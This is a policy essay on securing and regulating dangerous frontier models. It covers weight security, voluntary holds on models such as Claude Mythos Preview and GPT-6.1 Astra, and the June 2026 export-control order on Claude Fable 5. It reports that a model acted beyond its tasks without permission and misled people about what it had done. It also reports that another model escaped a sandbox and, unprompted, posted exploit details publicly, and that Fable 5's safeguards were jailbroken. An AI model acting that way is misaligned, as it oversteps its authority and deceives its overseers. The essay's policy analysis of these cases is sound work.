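| Immediate interim measures | 0.61% | 0.05% | 0.66% |
| Security set in advance | 0.06% | 0.03% | 0.09% |

A grace period gives the developer time to put good security in place. Anthropic first committed to an ASL-3 standard in September 2023 and activated it 20 months later, so a developer starting from nothing could not do the same in 30 days. Hurried work can also introduce new weaknesses. But a grace period on its own lets the developer leave the weights exposed after learning they are dangerous. The risk of theft may rise during those weeks, since news of the test result would make the weights more attractive to steal.

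Interim measures remove most of the risk remaining after the discovery. The law could require the developer to restrict access within a day, isolate one copy within two or three days, and delete the other copies or protect them the same way. It could then allow longer for audits and new hardware. This resembles the fallback in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but with deadlines. If the first test turned out to be a false alarm, the developer would have lost only a few weeks of convenient access to its model.

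Only security set in advance reduces the risk before the discovery, which on these figures is most of the risk. RAND raises the possibility of applying protections by default to potentially risky models that nobody has yet assessed. The difficulty is deciding which models are plausibly risky. Anthropic's 2023 policy required an internal forecast before each training run, including the likelihood that the model would reach the next safety level. A law could use a similar forecast and require stronger storage from the first checkpoint whenever that likelihood exceeded, say, 5%. For models right at that limit, the precaution would prove unnecessary 19 times out of 20. Developers would also be tempted to forecast just below the limit, so the regulator would have to compare past forecasts with results, or set a minimum based on what similar models can do.

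The best rule would combine security put in place in advance with interim measures. A developer would have to prepare for the results it considers plausible and have an emergency procedure for the rest. A grace period would apply only to security improvements that take months.

### What it would cost

Developers can object that strong security slows research and that a law would slow work on many models that turn out to be harmless. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the more disruptive measures. Some believed that weights could be secure only if a company cut access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Some considered limits on outbound data very useful, with almost no drawbacks, while others thought they were ineffective and seriously harmful to legitimate work. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*,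 security teams at the AI companies want stronger protection but are trying not to slow development.

Anthropic introduced ASL-3 at what it considered a reasonable cost, which partly answers this objection. A smaller company might find the same controls much harder to afford, but it could still keep fewer copies of its weights and isolate any model it was not actively using. The developer of the example model had weights in three places from 1 March and could have deleted the copies it did not need without a large security team. A legal duty would also reduce the competitive disadvantage that worries Anthropic, because rivals under the same law would face similar costs.

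Foreign competitors may not have to strengthen security for their weights. Most of the leading Chinese models that outsiders know about have public weights, and RAND points out that securing particular copies of a public model has no value. If a public model reaches the same dangerous capability, the law should release other developers from the duty to secure their own weights on account of that capability. Until then, preventing theft gives governments time to prepare.

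The objection is strongest at SL5. If the worst plausible result calls for protection that nobody can yet provide, requiring that protection in advance amounts to banning the model's training. A legislature might reasonably want such a ban, but it should debate and enact it openly instead of introducing it through a security standard.

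## Claude Mythos Preview and other finished models held back in 2026

The developer of a dangerous model has to protect it from theft and also decide whether customers and its own staff may use it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had finished Claude Mythos Preview but would not offer it to the general public, largely because the model was so good at breaking into software. OpenAI and Google held back models of their own later in the year, and Anthropic delayed another in November. The companies held these models back voluntarily and decided for themselves how long to wait and whom to exempt. A law requiring such holds would have to settle those questions in advance.

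### What Mythos Preview could do

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be very capable. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours reviewing an early version's behaviour before letting staff use it widely from 24 February. Testers then found that the model could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to crash or take over a computer.

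Anthropic was more worried about the model's exploits than about the flaws it found. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most concerned by the model's ability to combine its exploits into complete attacks. Only a month before the announcement, Anthropic had described its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

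In one test, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an old version of the Firefox browser, and had it try five times per group to gain control of the program. Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits in 250 attempts and gained partial control another 29 times, according to Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts at the original task.

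The details make the Firefox result look less alarming. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines a compromised program, and almost every success relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed. Anthropic repeated the test without those bugs. According to hugobowne's *Firefox 147*, a page of notes on the system card, Mythos Preview still made some progress in 85.2% of attempts but gained full control in only 4.4%. Opus 4.6 made progress in 7.6% and almost never gained full control.

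Another test made one run at each of roughly 7,000 points where programs accept input, across about a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic graded the worst crash from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten separate, fully patched programs.

The standard tests were mostly too easy for the model. It solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, in each of ten trials. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in reproducing known flaws, it scored 0.83, against 0.67 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore tested it on finding unreported flaws, which it could not have memorised. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and yielded a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the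 model's reports on various programs and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview to find a way into a system and had a working exploit by the next morning.

Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do any of this, so a regulator who had read the training plan would have found no training in hacking to object to. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which they say also made the model better at fixing flaws.

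Outside tests support the claim of a large advance but also show its limits. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The system card describes one simulated attack on a corporate network that would have taken an expert more than ten hours. But the model failed on a simulation of industrial control systems and found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* notes that it could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself. Epoch AI checked about fifteen hacking benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in writing exploits. A general release would therefore have put small organisations with outdated software at greater risk than banks with full-time security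 teams.

Anthropic states in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to hold back Claude Mythos Preview. A law that only required the company to follow that policy would have let it sell the model to anyone.

### Access through Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave access to the model to organisations that could use it to repair software, rather than withholding it from everyone. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the public heard of it.

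The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work, and automated classifiers monitored their use of the model. The classifiers looked for everyday tasks such as searching for flaws, riskier work such as writing exploits, and uses that are almost never innocent, such as building computer worms. Anthropic did not block any of these uses, because defenders sometimes need to do the same things as attackers. To protect against a dishonest partner, it therefore relied on vetting beforehand and detection afterwards. That is reasonable with 50 organisations but gets harder to maintain with each one added. In April, an unauthorised group reached the model through a contractor's access.

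On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of their software could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. On 6 October the company replaced this arrangement with three tiers of access, for which qualifying security professionals could apply.

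General release came sooner than Anthropic's June announcement suggested. Anthropic had written that releasing such abilities to everyone would take highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. Later that month it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. The government then used export law to suspend access. Anthropic may have made quick progress, but it had described the condition for general release only in broad terms, so outsiders had no standard against which to check the new safeguards. Two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, had the strongest hacking skills of any that Anthropic had released.

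### Later holds at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of its capabilities. On 7 August the company said that it "cannot rule out" that the unfinished model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI restricted both its staff and its customers while the result was still uncertain.

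OpenAI ended this hold within weeks. On 1 September it announced that a small group, including the US government and companies it declined to name, would get the model first, according to Fortune (2026). It released GPT-6 Astra that month but kept the most advanced hacking features for selected testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had said it would. OpenAI judged that its own safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". A developer can therefore restrict a model's riskiest capabilities while releasing most of the model to the public.

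OpenAI held back its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason. On 28 September it said that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better at working without help, but in internal tests it took actions beyond its assigned tasks without asking permission. It also misled people about what it had and had not done, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), which cites a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) calls the decision a delay, while other outlets call it a cancellation.

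A law based only on capability thresholds would have missed GPT-6.1 Astra because its problem was how it behaved, although ability and behaviour were connected. Kobie (2026), *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reports that Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorisation and getting it to persist when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra significantly safer than an earlier model in higher-risk situations, so a good result for one version did not reliably predict how the next would behave.

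Two days later, Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now and give it only a limited release. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to safety concerns. By then, three of the leading American developers had held back a finished model within six months.

Anthropic announced its next hold on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay its latest model by six weeks and limit employees' use of it. He wrote that, without matching safeguards, the model was more likely to help criminals or take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic has also given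 outside evaluators, including METR, access to its models similar to that of its employees.

Axios reported in November that staff at Anthropic doubted whether some models could be released. The company replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Its experience with Mythos Preview supports this. During a test, a simulated user told an early version, which staff were already using, to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. Despite the 24-hour review, the model did so and then, unprompted, posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites.

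### What defenders gain, and who is left out

Restricted access gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have the same tool. By 2 June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Carlini and colleagues compare the model to fuzzers, programs that find bugs by feeding software random input. Fuzzers became an important part of defence, despite early fears that they would mainly help attackers. The researchers expect the same of language models eventually, but warn that attackers could benefit first if developers release models carelessly.

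Finding flaws doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes them. When Anthropic announced the model, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, and by June the company described checking, reporting and patching as the bottleneck. Ten thousand flaws in eight weeks is about 1,250 a week. If maintainers could fix 500 a week, 6,000 would remain after eight weeks, and fixing those would take another twelve weeks even if nobody found more. At that rate, if the hold ended after eight weeks, the model would be released with more than half of the known flaws still open.

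Rivals limit how long this advantage can last. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra came only two months later. The thresholds differ, so the two can't be compared exactly, but relying on a full year of exclusive access would have been risky. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, still makes a good case for the hold. Even a few months were worth having, because giving the model to anyone with a credit card would have supplied attackers with unknown flaws in essentially all software.

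Companies without access have reason to complain. Anthropic chose the partners, and three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to its models through their cloud services. A small security firm competing with a partner had to work without the best tool available. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced tools, and about 200 organisations had them. Starting with the software that the most people depend on is sensible, though it favours large companies. An unpublished list of recipients is much harder to defend. OpenAI may have had security reasons for not naming the companies that received GPT-6 Astra first, but the secrecy also prevented anyone from checking for favouritism.

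The developer has the greatest advantage. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic could in theory have used the exploits itself. It could also use the model to build better models. In a staff survey, technical employees estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, although Anthropic calculated that its overall research was moving less than twice as fast. Withholding a model from sale while still using it internally can therefore widen the gap between a developer and everyone else.

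Voluntary holds also put the more cautious company at a disadvantage. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to go public and that their differences could put them on separate release schedules. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's November delay will encourage others to call for a wider halt, but has also suggested that the company won't stand by while competitors pass it. A legal hold would at least apply the same rule to every developer within the country's jurisdiction.

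### What a legal hold must specify

A ban on "release" would be too narrow because it would not cover internal use. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced that it was holding the model back. During a legal hold, staff should be able to test the model and build safeguards for it on isolated computers, but not use it for ordinary work or to train other models. Anthropic plans to experiment with a milder restriction, waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train later ones. Stopping all internal use would be a mistake, because the developer could not find out how dangerous the model is or fix it.

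The law also has to specify who may have access. It could adopt Anthropic's criterion of how many people an attack on an organisation would harm, along with minimum security requirements and monitoring. The developer should not make the final choice, because it has customers to please. Anthropic itself has suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind. Such a body could publish its criteria, keep sensitive names confidential and give rejected applicants its reasons.

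Several events could justify ending a hold. Further tests might show that the first result was a false alarm, or the developer might build safeguards that outside testers cannot defeat in a set number of hours. Defenders might finish the most urgent repairs, or a rival might publish the weights of an equally capable model, in which case continuing the hold would achieve little. The developer of a model like GPT-6.1 Astra would have to show that it now behaves properly. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warns that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave the cause in place. Barez wants evidence that the improvement holds on other tests, and independent oversight of the decision.

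Without a time limit on holds, officials could ban a model indefinitely by never making a decision. But if a hold expired and couldn't be renewed, a developer could wait it out without fixing anything. The law could set each hold at 90 days and let the authority renew it only with current evidence and written reasons. Anthropic's November delay similarly has a review date and can be extended, but the company reviews its own decision.

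Finally, a developer needs a quick way to appeal to a court or tribunal when someone else puts its model on hold. The model should stay on hold until the appeal is decided. Evaluators should also be able to appeal if they think the authority has lifted a hold too early, because otherwise only the side that wants to release the model could challenge a mistake.

### The example model

Suppose a law of this kind applies to the example model, and the developer appeals immediately.

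| Date | What happens under the hold |
|---|---|
| 1 May | Release of the full model is barred; staff may use it only for testing and safeguards |
| 15 May | The independent body approves the first outside users |
| 31 May | Deadline for the tribunal's decision |
| 30 July | The hold expires unless the authority renews it |

If the tests of 1 May showed that the model could hack, software maintainers would have 76 days, from 15 May to 30 July, to find and fix flaws. The authority could then base its renewal decision partly on how many serious flaws remained unfixed.

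Restricted access would help much less if the model could guide a novice in making a biological weapon. Vaccine developers and companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA might have good uses for it, but protecting a population from a new disease takes longer than patching a browser. The authority should approve far fewer users and expect to renew the hold, probably until the developer has working safeguards.

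In either case, the distilled version has been public since 15 April. The authority would need to test it before 30 July, because holding back the full model protects people much less if the distilled version has most of the same dangerous ability.

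## The June 2026 export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government stopped both models by requiring an export licence before any foreigner could use them. Anthropic had itself chosen to hold back an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Officials already knew that the underlying model was very good at hacking, but they learned late that someone had found a way around the safeguards on the public version. An agency could also use the same powers against a released model that turned out to be more capable than its developer had forecast.

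### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the version for the general public, had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Anthropic had given the government a preview. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had also told officials the release date several times and that they had not objected.

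On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies also contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, officials told the company at 1 p.m. that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which they did not explain.

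In the formal letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign person anywhere, including inside the United States. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, gave no basis for the restriction and set no end date, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

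| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | The president signs an executive order setting up voluntary review of frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department sends its letter; Anthropic shuts off both models worldwide |
| 23 June | A customer sues to overturn the order |
| 26 June | The department allows listed "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 |
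| 30 June | The department withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The 26 June letter also let the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5, but it left Fable 5 blocked. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes some sense because the government knew who would be using it.

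### Two accounts of the weakness

Amazon's researchers had used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its filters. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much this proved.

David Sacks, formerly the administration's chief AI adviser, gave the government's side the day after the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relays his claim that the bypass made Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities accessible through the consumer product. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, but Amodei refused and the government acted "reluctantly". An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because none had reached Mythos's level.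 Semafor reported another motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the bypass.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that three less capable models had found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Before release, testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it.

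Anthropic's comparison with other models is the best public evidence on the specific finding. A bypass adds little danger if weaker models will do the same work without one. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a stake in the result, but the government published no competing results in June. Sacks's worry is harder to dismiss if a small breach was the first sign of a larger one. To show that, officials would have needed evidence that the technique also unlocked abilities that only Mythos had, such as finding serious unknown flaws.

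Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose failure had justified the order. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

### What an "is informed" letter does

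The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. To control a new kind of item, BIS would normally write a public rule and might invite comments first. It can instead use an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports, and the requirement applies immediately.

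BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, including Nvidia in 2025. They usually concern specific buyers and often come before a broader public rule, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreigner in the world.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. One is a regulation about foreign military intelligence. According to the text on BIS's website, the bureau can require a licence by individual notice if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order applied worldwide, so a hospital in Canada needed a licence on the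 same terms as a Russian intelligence agency. Mayer Brown thinks Mythos's reported hacking skills give the concern about military intelligence some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide restriction.

The other ground is the Act's section on emerging technologies essential to national security. It allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required" (quoted from LegalFix's copy of the statute). But those controls apply to technology identified under an earlier part of the same section. The official text, GovInfo's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, requires that identification to go through a regular process that involves the Defense, Energy and State Departments and includes a period for public comment. It is unclear whether Commerce can impose an interim control before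 that process is complete.

The order could reach people inside the United States under the deemed export doctrine, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the US as an export to that person's country. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, but a French engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa is. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to let some of its own staff use its models.

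### Whether access to a model is an export

A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that ordinary use of a model involves no release, because a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. BIS said in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. If using Fable 5 is like using any other cloud service, Commerce had no authority to keep foreigners in the United States from using it. Employees who handle the weights directly are an exception, since they do receive the technology.

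According to the essay, the government will probably argue that a foreign laboratory could distil the model, so access might eventually give away much of what the weights contain. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek, among others, of doing this. But the regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that, by the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat session a release.

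The government's past conduct seriously weakens its case, even though distillation may be easier than reconstructing source code and a court might give officials some latitude on national security. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if BIS already had that power.

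Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face and suggests another theory. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so a model's instructions for a cyberattack, which users plainly do receive, might qualify. But the letter applied to the models as a whole and named no controlled items that their answers would help someone develop. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that most of the answers did not exist yet, so blocking them in advance again meant controlling potential access.

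The government could instead have listed the models as a controlled item. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule creating a classification for model weights, but in May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act supports sanctions that already cover some cloud services, but it bars controls on "informational materials", and a court might decide that these include a model's answers. The essay concludes that no single body of law clearly supports what the department did.

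Commerce has not since fixed the problem. A rule that took effect on 19 November formally removed the classification for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The same rule restricts remote access to advanced chips by companies based in China and some other countries. Exporters need a licence for chips they know are going to a data centre that will provide such access above a certain amount. The licence therefore applies to a shipment of hardware, which is a much more conventional export than the use of a chatbot.

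### Questions from Congress

House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. They asked what evidence supported the finding of a military-intelligence risk, who had tested the model, and whether other models, including some with public weights, had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the facts and had a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to end the order. The answers were due on 26 June, the day the department partly relaxed the order.

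Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler told Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call." When asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

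Kessler also testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their approval to issue an "is informed" letter. That is how BIS handles such letters in general, but it does not resolve the four members' question about the emerging-technology section, which has its own interagency process.

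Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Ami Bera, another Democrat, doubted that the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the procedure in the 2 June executive order. That procedure, which is supposed to be voluntary, lets companies give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that the executive order rules out mandatory licensing and argues that the June letter imposed it anyway.

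### The order as an emergency measure

The order's great advantage was speed. About a day passed between Amazon's call and the shutdown, which worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) gives the best argument for acting this way: if officials believe that a bypass has unlocked dangerous abilities, they should stop the export first and settle the technical questions afterwards. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon could do irreparable harm during a month of hearings.

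Officials could have acted just as fast and still told Anthropic why. The company says it had received only verbal evidence when it published its statement that night. A developer can't fix a weakness quickly if it has to guess what the weakness is. Without written reasons, outsiders also couldn't tell whether the order came from a real emergency or a grudge. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the new order, but Sacks denied any connection.

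Export law was also poorly suited to the danger. The letter restricted foreigners, so it would have allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5. The order protected the public from American misuse only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. It also kept out foreign researchers who might have helped repair the safeguards, and security teams in allied countries who had been using the models to find flaws in their own systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Some of the damage outlasted the order. Lawfare reports that a Japanese AI company advertised its next model as free from the risk of export controls.

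Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the letter did not provide for a prompt hearing before an independent decision-maker. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order vacated, The Next Web (2026) reported. A week later the department withdrew the order on its own.

The letter of 12 June set no test for ending the restriction, and the settlement covered much more than the reported bypass. DW cites a Reuters report that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic announced that it would give the government earlier access to future models, share information about serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. These may all be good ideas, but an official who can switch off a company's main product indefinitely can extract promises that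 no law requires, and another company might have to make different ones.

The order also creates a problem for laws that depend on people reporting danger. Amazon reported a weakness its researchers had found, and within a day hundreds of millions of people had lost access to the product. A developer that finds a similar weakness in its own model now has a reason to keep quiet until it has a fix. Officials using an emergency power will get better information if people who report problems can expect a proportionate response.

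In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic said it would accept government authority to block unsafe models under a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Two days earlier, Amodei had proposed that the government could block a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks, with protections against favouritism. The June order met none of these conditions very well. A weakness of the company's proposal is that the public would keep using the model during the outside assessment, which takes time. Anthropic's October draft bill could be slower still, because the Commerce Department would have to win in court before it could block a model.

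A statute could keep the speed of the June order and add most of the protections. Officials could immediately suspend a model for all users for up to 14 days if they sent the developer their evidence within 24 hours. Independent testers would check whether the weakness gave people dangerous abilities they could not get elsewhere. The suspension would end after 14 days unless a tribunal extended it. The department would therefore have had to persuade a tribunal to keep Fable 5 offline after 26 June. Instead, it kept the model blocked for four more days without having to persuade anyone. The European Commission's power to restrict or recall a model is closer to this proposal than the June order was, because the AI Act guarantees the provider procedural rights.

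### The example model

Suppose BIS hears about the test result on 1 May and that day sends the developer a letter in the same terms as the letter Anthropic received, naming only the full model. Suppose also that one of the three storage sites is abroad.

| Copy or use | Effect of the letter |
|---|---|
| Foreign employees who work with the weights | They must stop until BIS grants a licence |
| Copies at the two American sites | They may stay under ordinary security |
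| Copy at the foreign site | It may stay under ordinary security; sending it to another foreign country needs a licence |
| Release of the full model to Americans only | Allowed |
| Distilled version released on 15 April | Not covered |

The government's legal position would be stronger than it was in June, because the letter would mainly affect people who handle the weights. The letter would do less to reduce the danger, since the developer would not have to improve its security or withhold the model domestically. A second letter naming the distilled version might also fail if the developer had published that version's weights, because the regulations exempt widely disseminated software.

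The developer might also need its foreign engineers to find and isolate the copies. BIS could exempt these engineers, as it did for Anthropic's foreign staff, but that exemption took two weeks.

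## Checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and distilled copies

An order that names models, as the American letter of June 2026 did, leaves open what happens to other models made from them. When a developer discovers that a model has unexpectedly crossed a capability threshold, it may already have dozens of checkpoints, several compressed copies and a distilled version on sale, and its customers may have fine-tuned versions of their own. The European Commission treats almost everything a developer makes from its own model as the same model. American state laws mostly use training compute to decide which models they cover, so a small model derived from a dangerous one can fall outside them. Neither approach works well for models that outsiders derive from the original.

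### Earlier and later checkpoints

An earlier checkpoint is usually weaker than the finished model, but anyone who holds it can continue the training. Suppose the example model trained at a steady pace for 59 days. A checkpoint from six days before the end would lack about 8×10^23 of the 8×10^24 operations. At their rated speed, 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips could make up the difference in about a month, compared with almost ten months for the whole run. A thief with suitable training data could therefore get most of the finished model's value from a checkpoint the developer regards as obsolete.

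Post-training can add even more to an old model. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the Chinese company made Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by giving its earlier model Kimi K3 much more post-training. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that an unrestricted version of the new model solved 90.5%. The score on the company's test of long coding tasks rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%. A developer that tracked only average scores could miss a jump like the one in hacking.

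If a developer finds a dangerous ability in a later version of a model, it has little reason to store the earlier version under weaker security, because a thief with enough computing power could repeat the post-training.

The European guidelines count a developer's later work as part of the same model, so the developer's own fine-tuning never creates a new one, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) reports that the Commission's earlier working documents would have recognised a distinct model whenever the original developer's changes used more than a third of the original training compute.

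The final version prevents a developer from escaping its duties by retraining a model and renaming it. But it also means a jump like Moonshot's does not by itself require a new notice. The developer of a model in the strictest class only has to keep its risk assessment up to date. California's SB 53 also covers a developer's later training, but only by adding the compute used to the original total.

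### Fine-tuned versions and the one-third rule

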